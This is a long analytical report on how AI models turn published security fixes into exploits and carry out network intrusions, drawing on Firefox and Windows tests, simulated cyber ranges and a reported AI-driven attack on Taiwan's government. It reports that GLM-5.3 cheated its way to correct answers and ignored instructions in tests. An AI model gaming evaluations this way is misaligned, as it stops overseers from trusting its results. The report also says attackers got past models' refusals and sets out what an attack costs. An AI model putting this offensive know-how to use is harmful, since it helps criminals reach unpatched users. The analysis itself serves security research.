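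Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to lead to an attack, which helps administrators decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to one. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of these 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which Microsoft based on human researchers, may need to change. The 13 proofs of concept are weak evidence for this because they only cause crashes, which don't give an attacker control. Mythos Preview also built a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to lead to an attack, which is stronger evidence.

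The speed matters because even organisations that update promptly take longer to install a fix than the model took to exploit it. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic service for company computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those machines received the update.

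### What the test left out

None of the eight Firefox exploits could have taken over a visitor's computer on its own. The researchers ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser. In the real Firefox, the part that displays a web page runs inside a *sandbox*, which restricts its access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who gains control of the engine is still inside the sandbox and needs a second flaw to get out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a flaw that lets an attacker out of the sandbox is also useless until the attacker controls something inside it.

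The researchers also told the models which changes repaired security flaws. A real attacker has to pick those changes out from ordinary ones, and Mozilla describes them vaguely to make that difficult. The Firefox engines carried extra instrumentation for detecting memory errors, and the Windows machine crashed as soon as one occurred, so the models could tell right away when they had triggered the flaw. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

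They nevertheless conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's fixes into working exploits "in a single afternoon". This overstates their results. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours and worked only on an isolated engine, and expert researchers had prepared the test. The more limited finding is still important because a model did most of the work that had previously required scarce specialists, for a few thousand dollars.

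In June, though, Anthropic still decided who could use that model. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* suggested, without citing a test, that open-source models probably had similar abilities to the public Claude models, three of which had built one or two engine exploits each. Epoch AI ran such a test in the autumn, when a stronger open-weight model was available.

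### GLM-5.3 against the whole browser

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a complete copy of Firefox and asked it for a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. With that access, an attacker could take saved passwords or login cookies and sign in to the visitor's accounts.

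The researchers tested the model on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. For each version, the model received a few simple tools and only the information public on the day of release. According to KIberblick, the researchers told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, then gave it no more help. The model had to recognise which changes were security fixes, choose the ones it could use, and plan the attack.

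GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. The compute for each version cost about $1,000 at hosting companies' prices.

After learning about a flaw from its fix, GLM-5.3 still had to build a working exploit. In one attempt, it used a published fix to gain some control over the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reading the file. After crashes and failed approaches, it found a series of steps that got past those protections. No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could just as easily describe it that way.

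According to KIberblick, the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt. The published fix alone wouldn't have been enough, so these attacks are only partly a case of turning a fix into an exploit. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February, and either those searches missed this flaw or nobody had fixed it yet. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

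The $1,000 is the cost of repeating an attack that the researchers had already learned to carry out. In total, they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker probably wouldn't need all of this, because the researchers had to keep the model from seeing information published after each release date, whereas an attacker targeting today's Firefox can use the internet. But some of the money went on learning what worked, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that too. The first success would probably cost an attacker well over $1,000 and well under $100,000, and each later one would be much cheaper.

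Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none succeeded. They warn that this isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might have worked with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. The result does show that spending this much on GLM-5.3 doesn't guarantee a successful attack on every browser.

### Why one usable fix is enough

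The Anthropic and Epoch experiments set different tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Kernel of a running machine | Complete browser |
| Starting material | Changed source code | Compiled programs and a short description | Everything public on release day |
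| Who chose the flaw | The researchers | The researchers | The model |
| Test of success | Reading a protected file from the engine | Full control from a limited account | Stealing a file from a visitor |
| Best result | 8 of 18 fixes | 8 of 21 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |

Mythos Preview's eight out of 18 can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's six out of six because the first figure counts fixes and the second counts releases. Anthropic gave the models one fix at a time and recorded a failure if they couldn't exploit it. Epoch's model could choose where to start and skip any fix it found too difficult. That freedom and the time limit of two days made its task easier, but having to break the whole browser made it harder.

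An attacker has the same freedom to choose. If a model has a probability *q* of exploiting each fix, independently of the others, its chance of exploiting at least one out of *n* is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

At Mythos Preview's rate of 8 in 18, five fixes give a 95% chance of at least one exploit. At Opus 4.6's rate of 1 in 18, the same chance takes about 52 fixes. Software makers may well publish that many. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 had 167 security fixes. Some were presumably visible in Mozilla's public code while 158.0.1 was still the latest version.

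These numbers overstate what an attacker can expect. The rates are for the engine alone, and many of the 167 flaws were probably useless for an attack. Braun and Kerschbaumer also caution that counts of catalogued flaws don't measure security reliably, because software makers don't have to give catalogue numbers to flaws they discover themselves. The formula also fails if the model lacks a skill that every attack on the program requires. That may have happened with Chrome. Its October update had 52 security fixes, so a shortage of fixes to work from probably didn't cause the failure.

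A successful attacker would also have had some time to use the exploit. The six versions of Firefox were current for 40 days in total, or a little under a week each. An exploit that took 12 to 48 hours to build would have left about five or six days before the next version, and longer against users who were slow to update. At $1,000 per version, keeping a working exploit for a year would cost about $52,000 if every attempt succeeded. By the break-even rule, that is a small fixed cost for a criminal who can get even a small fraction of Firefox's 200 million users to open the malicious page.

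### Whether the attacker needed a match with Mythos Preview

The Firefox attack didn't require an open-weight model as capable overall as Mythos Preview. Visitors to the malicious page would have lost their files even though GLM-5.3 scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index and no result suggests that GLM-5.3 could exploit 8 out of 18 fixes chosen by somebody else.

Parity with restricted models mattered even less, because an attacker who needs one exploit for this week's Firefox doesn't need a model that can build hundreds. By early November, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 exploits that gained higher privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*.

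It is less clear how far below Mythos Preview a model could be and still succeed. Epoch's experiment can't show that a much weaker model would have been enough, because GLM-5.3 was close to a snapshot match in the skill the attack needed. Fasano and colleagues put its ability to build complete exploits in the same class as Mythos Preview's. The better evidence for a lower threshold is that Opus 4.6 built one engine exploit in Anthropic's test. CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking in general, so an open-weight model may have been able to do the same by June. But an attacker would also have needed a way out of the sandbox to steal any files.

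The Epoch result also shows a drawback of the defenders' head start. Defenders use the strongest models to find flaws and then publish fixes, which can reveal where the flaws are. A weaker model that could never have found such a flaw may then be able to exploit it. Antipov reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, and that it has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can turn some fixes for flaws found by stronger models into exploits.

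The fixes are still worth making. A user who installs one is permanently protected from that flaw, while the attacker's advantage lasts only as long as the patch gap. Mozilla argues that early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools, which is plausible given how many it has fixed. But only people who have updated benefit, and attackers now have more clues to use against everyone else.

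### Which software this puts at risk

Open-weight models had crossed the threshold for Firefox by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August 2026, or at the latest by 17 September, when the first Firefox version that Epoch tested became current. That was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The finding is uncertain partly because Ament and colleagues, who imitated a hacker with little skill, had worked out their method beforehand and know more about running models than most criminals do. It is most likely to hold for a competent attacker who can tolerate some failures.

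The threshold may have risen again on 27 October, when Firefox 159.0 closed the unpublished flaw that the latest attacks needed. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but they didn't establish whether GLM-5.3 could find another flaw to use instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro might do better, since its early benchmark results suggested it was stronger at this kind of work. The Chrome result is also inconclusive, because it shows only that GLM-5.3 failed with one approach.

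Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself, and Mozilla can ship urgent fixes outside the normal schedule. They argue that if Firefox's patch gap is long enough for an attack, most other software's gaps must be too. This is a good argument about how much time attackers have, but it doesn't show that other software is equally easy to exploit. A browser runs programs written by the attacker, which gives him far more ways to influence it than he would have with, say, a device that accepts only short messages from the network. On the other hand, browser makers have spent years adding protections that many other products lack.

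According to KIberblick, Ament and colleagues worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems and medical devices, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on one supplier for updates. An exploit for any of these would stay useful for much longer than one for Firefox, so an attacker could justify spending more on it, and it wouldn't matter much whether the model took two hours or two weeks. GLM-5.3 is probably already good enough to turn some fixes for the open-source software in such devices into exploits, though this is an inference from a different kind of target.

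Closed-source software is the largest gap in the evidence. Mythos Preview built Windows exploits without the source code, so keeping source code secret won't by itself keep attackers out. Opus 4.8 built none for Windows, though it built two for the Firefox engine, which suggests that Windows exploits require a more capable model. Ament and colleagues didn't test any open-weight model on closed-source programs, but they expect the danger to grow as models get better at reconstructing readable code from compiled programs.

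Kimi K3.1 Pro is the obvious candidate to cross this threshold next, because it matched the successor to Mythos Preview on three of AISI's simulated networks. But breaking into a network takes different skills from reading compiled code, so running K3.1 Pro on Anthropic's 21 Windows fixes would be a much better test. Even if it succeeded on eight of them, the exploits would help only attackers who could already run programs on the victim's machine. The result wouldn't show whether the model could use a fix to get into Windows from outside.

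## Running a whole intrusion without expert help

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine, and the data worth stealing is often somewhere else. The attacker then has to explore the network, find passwords, move from machine to machine and copy the data out. Few people can do all of this, so a model that did it unaided would let many more people carry out serious break-ins. But some attackers can benefit from a model that does much less.

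### How much a model has to do alone

An expert mainly wants to get through a network faster and can take over when the model gets stuck. If a novice's model gets stuck at step 20, the intrusion ends there, so a novice needs a model that at least sometimes completes every step.

A group that wants to run many intrusions at once may have an expert, but one person can't closely supervise dozens of break-ins. The group needs a model that gets far enough on its own that the expert only has to handle the most promising victims. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. The security company Trend Micro tracks a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around the New Year, with an AI agent helping at every stage. Only some of those break-ins led to data theft, but a group with six victims doesn't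 need to succeed against all of them.

A simple calculation shows how much these needs differ. Suppose that an intrusion has 32 steps and that a model gets each one right with probability *s*, independently of the others. Without help, it finishes with probability *s*³², which is about one run in ten at 93% per step and about half at 98%. An expert who fixed every failure would step in about twice per run with the weaker model and, on average, less than once with the stronger one. The improvement therefore saves an expert one or two interventions per run, but it makes a novice about five times as likely to finish.

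### The Last Ones

AISI tests this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best-known is The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network on which GLM-5.2 stalled. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the model starts with access to the network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, exploiting flaws and working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

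The model works with Kali Linux, a standard collection of security-testing tools, and may process up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit for AISI's narrow tasks. That is far more text than a model can hold in its working memory, so the test software condenses earlier work during the run.

| Model | Type | Date | Average step reached | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | about 11 | None |
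| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | April 2026 | below Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) took this as a sign that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its release didn't end the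 head start by itself.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to get through The Last Ones. Moonshot had promised to release its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The model failed at the hardest part of exploit-building in the same assessment, so getting through a network like The Last Ones seems to require less capability than writing a complete browser exploit.

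One success in ten runs is weak evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. On average, Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older and never finished. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven runs out of ten.

Kimi K3 must also have been fairly reliable in the early steps and failed more often later on. A model that failed equally often at every step and finished one run in ten would get through about 12 steps on average, but Kimi K3 reached step 17. An expert could let it do the early work and take over when it slowed down. The same is probably true even of GLM-5.2, which reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested. Open-weight models were therefore probably useful to experts by June. The earliest reasonable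 date for a novice already inside a weakly defended network is late July, and only if the novice could put up with many failures.

### Networks with stronger defences

The Last Ones has no security software and is full of deliberate weaknesses. AISI has since built harder ranges, and in December it published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three of them. Moonshot had said in October that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI still found that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which was four and a half months older. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests.

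Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the defences and the success rates.

| Range | Defences and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods switched off, signed network traffic; model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines, accounts with fewer privileges; model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
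| Zero Energy | No deliberate way through, and none known to the security reviewers | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The first range resembles a small company that has followed basic security advice, such as signing traffic so that an intruder can't secretly alter messages between machines. Both models still completed the intrusion sometimes. Even in failed runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average, and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

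The defences probably helped, but the tests don't show by how much. The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. Mythos 5, its slightly stronger successor, finished Doing Life in only two of ten, even though that range has fewer steps and AISI allowed twice as many tokens. But the networks also differ in other ways, and ten runs is a very small sample. Together, the two models finished five of 20 runs on Doing Life and one of 20 on the advanced version. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The advanced range also moved the starting point outside the network, so the results don't show whether the patches or the extra distance made it harder.

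A model that can start from outside the network matters a great deal to a novice, who would otherwise have to find another way in or buy access. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the advanced range in one of ten attempts, which shows that an open-weight model can now sometimes carry out a whole intrusion, from a public website to the end of the attack path. The range provided a vulnerable website, and the model was still no more reliable than Kimi K3 was on The Last Ones.

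Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced range. These totals may be higher, because a stuck model can keep running until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. The figures are also based on an online service's prices, and an attacker who wants no outside record of the work would have to run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which means it takes up about 1,500 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in only four bits. The eight H200 chips that Saxe imagined in a warehouse hold about 1,130 gigabytes. The attacker would therefore need more hardware than GLM-5.2 required, which a criminal group could afford more easily than a lone novice.

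The two models tied on Zero Energy only because both failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Twelve failures don't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro can never succeed, since a model with a 20% chance of success per run would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

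Closed models have already gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run by finding routes that AISI had not built in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less alarming, since the model had no success against fully hardened targets. The results may differ only because the two testers mean different things by "hardened".

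Defenders of a network as well secured as Zero Energy therefore still have a head start. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, or somewhat earlier if one counts from GPT-6 Astra. AISI also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an automated break-in at an unnamed Asian government. Taiwan confirmed the next day that it had been the target, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Over four days in July, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 accounts and copied about 2,500 personnel records. The operation then spread to the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government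 email system, the security company Tenable reports in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

Many reports called the attack open-source, referring to the software that ran the agents. The attacker combined two freely available programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, with additional software that coordinated up to eight agents at a time. Programs like these pass instructions between a language model and a computer. They work with either a closed model over the internet or an open-weight model on a private machine, so the label doesn't show which kind the attacker used.

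Axios kept this distinction, writing of "open-source AI agents". TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* reported "eight open-source AI models", probably because there were eight agents, but these could all have used the same model. The AI Incident Database lists Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and "large language models" without naming any model. Tenable names a DeepSeek model, but in connection with a different attacker. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the model used against Taiwan was open-weight or closed. The attacker had to overcome the model's refusals, but that doesn't show which kind it was, because developers train both kinds to refuse.

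Tenable places the attack between 1 and 4 July, before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the model was open-weight, it was presumably no better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by then. In that case, a model that typically stalled a third of the way through The Last Ones was enough to break into a government, and results on that cyber range would be a poor guide to how capable a model attackers need. If the model was closed, the case shows only that its developer's controls failed.

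Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed this was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry called it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The ministry's description fits the details better, because people picked the targets, set the goals and built the framework, while the agents chose which systems to explore and which published techniques to try. Building such a framework takes skill, so the case is stronger evidence about skilled attackers who want to work faster than about novices. The agents used ordinary methods, exploiting weak passwords, careless settings and publicly known flaws.

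Dream is the only organisation to have published a technical analysis of the attacker's files, and it sells security products. The ministry's confirmation is strong evidence that the attack happened, but weaker evidence for Dream's account of what the agents decided without help.

The model used by the other attacker in Tenable's account is better documented. He paired Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model, though he may have used DeepSeek's online service rather than running the weights himself. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 traced him with moderate confidence to the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The agent searched for vulnerable systems by itself, but he did the confirmed break-ins by hand, stealing data from three targets and running commands on 11 others. Tenable says the case confirms that the barrier to this kind of attack is "collapsing". That seems right for finding victims, but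 the case doesn't show an open-weight model completing an intrusion.

### Whether a range resembles a real victim

Nobody is defending any of these ranges, which is the obvious objection to them. Irregular's tests suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evading detection, which AISI's ranges don't test, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

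*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which AI defenders change the network while an AI attacker is working. Comparing the attacker's performance with and without the defenders isolates their effect.

The objection is weaker if real victims are poorly defended too. A small company may have nobody reading its security alerts at night. Even the organisations that called in Mandiant took a median of nine days to discover ransomware, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day on a network much harder than most. Doing Life already has antivirus on every machine, and many real companies don't fully follow the basic guidance that it does.

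AISI's ranges may understate what an attacker could do, because AISI gives every model the same fairly standard set-up. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger lies increasingly in the whole system of model, harness, tools and freedom to act. The Toronto worm owed much of its success to its harness. A novice no longer has to build a harness, since Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) notes that anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI that automate each step of an intrusion.

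A more serious limitation is that The Last Ones and both Doing Life ranges contain a deliberate way through. Their success rates apply only to networks that have one. They also leave out cloud services, where many companies now keep their data. Suppose that a model finishes a fraction *p* of runs on a range, that a fraction *v* of real targets have a usable way through, and that defenders stop a fraction *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The success rate against real targets is then

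*p* × *v* × (1 − *d*).

This example uses Kimi K3.1 Pro's 30% result on Doing Life as *p*. The other two values are invented. If 20% of targets have a way through and defenders stop half the attacks, only 3% of attempts succeed. At $42 per run, each success costs $1,400 in model use on average.

A ransomware group would gladly pay that. A successful attack brings in roughly $43,000 on average, based on Verizon's figures. Even if the real success rate were 300 times lower than on the range, the attacks would still cover the cost of the model, though not the group's other costs. The range's lack of defenders therefore doesn't change the conclusion much for this attacker, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably already sufficient against poorly monitored companies.

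At the same 3% success rate, a novice would need about 33 attempts for each success, and every failure could leave evidence for the police. Some novices would accept that risk, as the intruder in Addis Ababa apparently did. A success rate measured on a range without defenders is nearly useless for predicting whether a spy could get into one particular ministry unnoticed.

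## Finding and exploiting new flaws in hardened software

An up-to-date phone or browser rarely has a known flaw, because fixes arrive automatically. The makers have also spent years *hardening* the software, which means adding protections that limit what an attacker gains from any one programming mistake. An attacker usually has to find a zero-day, often more than one, and then build an exploit that gets past those protections. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it could do this kind of work. Of all attacks, this kind is probably the most likely to still need a model close to the frontier.

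### Who needs this ability

Intelligence agencies need such exploits to get data from the phone of a specific person who installs updates promptly. Spyware makers, such as the Israeli company NSO Group, develop them for many governments at once. They can spread the cost of an exploit over all their customers, but when Apple or Google fixes the flaw, every customer may lose access and the spyware maker needs a new exploit.

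A few criminal groups, such as the one behind the Oracle thefts, also use zero-days, but business software like Oracle's generally lacks the layered protections of a modern browser. A model might therefore be able to find a zero-day in a company's document server long before it could break into a phone.

Most criminals don't need to find or exploit new flaws in hardened software. Only about a third of recorded intrusions began with an exploit of any kind, and many of those exploits used known flaws. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that excelled only at browser exploits would change little for a ransomware gang. It would matter more to a small state that can't hire the few people who write such exploits.

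### From reaching a flaw to running code

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the most detailed test of exploit-building, collects 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and Edge. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who sends it a working exploit for any one of them, even though the flaws are already public.

Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. ExploitBench instead divides exploiting a flaw into 16 steps on five levels, and a program checks each step, which makes it difficult to fake a result. For example, to test whether a model can read protected memory, the program puts a new random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it.

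| Level | What the model has to show | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | Its input runs the code that the fix changed | 2 |
| Triggering it | Its input makes the old version fail but not the repaired one | 3 |
| Limited control | It can read and change memory inside V8's own sandbox | 4 |
| Wider control | It can read and change memory outside that sandbox | 5 |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program and then run its own code | 2 |

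The last step, arbitrary code execution, is the most severe because the attacker is no longer limited to what the flaw allows and can run any code within the program's permissions. In a real browser, the outer sandbox keeps those permissions narrow.

Each model received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the published fix, and had 300 turns. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the flaws and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on a single flaw and only when using OpenAI's programming tool. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws without such a tool.

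The public models did best with one class of flaw in WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. None of them gained any control through flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds, so its advantage didn't come from a few unusually easy flaws.

### Kimi K3 stopped short of code execution

UK AISI and CAISI gave the same test to Kimi K3 in July. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 0 of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20 of 41. Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is far below the leaders' 49%. The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary customers can't use.

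Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that the gap may come from how Kimi K3 was trained. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about exploits, and a model trained on them could be good at programming but poor at finding and exploiting flaws.

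Even if the accusation is true, this obstacle didn't protect defenders for long. Three weeks after the institutes published their results, a different Chinese company announced a model that was much better at building exploits.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights. Until then it gave access to selected partners, and it reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

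The precaution resembled Project Glasswing but had an end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose on users of their most capable hacking models. Axios reports that Z.ai conceded it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Two weeks was also only a third of the median time organisations in Verizon's data took to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list.

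How Z.ai made the model matters more for forecasts than the delay does. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the download page for the weights, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by how much it improves.

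Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months without a new base model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which doesn't sell models, also found that GLM-5.3's exploit-building ability was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An ability that a company can add this quickly to an existing model could spread faster than the usual lag suggests.

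### Three assessments of the same model

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI, an outside tester, gave GLM-5.3 a higher score than Z.ai did, even though Z.ai sells the model and has a reason to report high scores. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the score from CAISI's 17 September assessment as 61.1%. The best American model scored 100%. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of hacking ability.

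Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's assessment, which sounded far more alarming. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench's flaws, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could be due to chance. In a second Anthropic test, on 100 tasks from widely used open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic interprets these results as crossing a threshold. That may be right, but 4% on 100 tasks is weak evidence by itself.

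CAISI and Anthropic each emphasised points that suit their own interests. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead, and it stressed that American models were ahead. Anthropic sells closed models and had defended withholding Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. It ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors.

The findings are nevertheless compatible, because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, while Anthropic compared it with its own Mythos Preview from April. The date four months before Z.ai's announcement was 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to a snapshot match with Mythos Preview but well short of parity with the best models of September.

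All of GLM-5.3's scores call for some care. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. The title of Pogorelec's (2026) article, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, indicates that the model got some right answers by cheating. Cheating is harder on ExploitBench, where a model can't guess the random numbers. Z.ai also blocked most of the internet during its own tests to prevent cheating.

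### Why finding flaws is not enough

Z.ai's announcement drew attention partly because GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which reporters described as a test of how well a model finds flaws. CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws that researchers had already catalogued, and a model passes by producing an input that triggers the flaw, usually causing a crash. ExploitGym, a third benchmark, has nearly 900 tasks and counts only complete exploits. The table gives Z.ai's published scores.

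| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |

GLM-5.2 achieved 92% of Mythos 5's score on CyberGym but solved fewer than a sixth as many tasks on ExploitGym. Anyone judging the danger of open-weight models in June would have concluded from CyberGym alone that the head start was over, but from ExploitGym that it had hardly begun to shrink.

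A model may be able to find a flaw but not exploit it, because an exploit has to make the program do a particular wrong thing on demand, even when protections such as a randomised memory layout hide the information the exploit needs. Some flaws, like the old one that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, are useful only for crashing machines.

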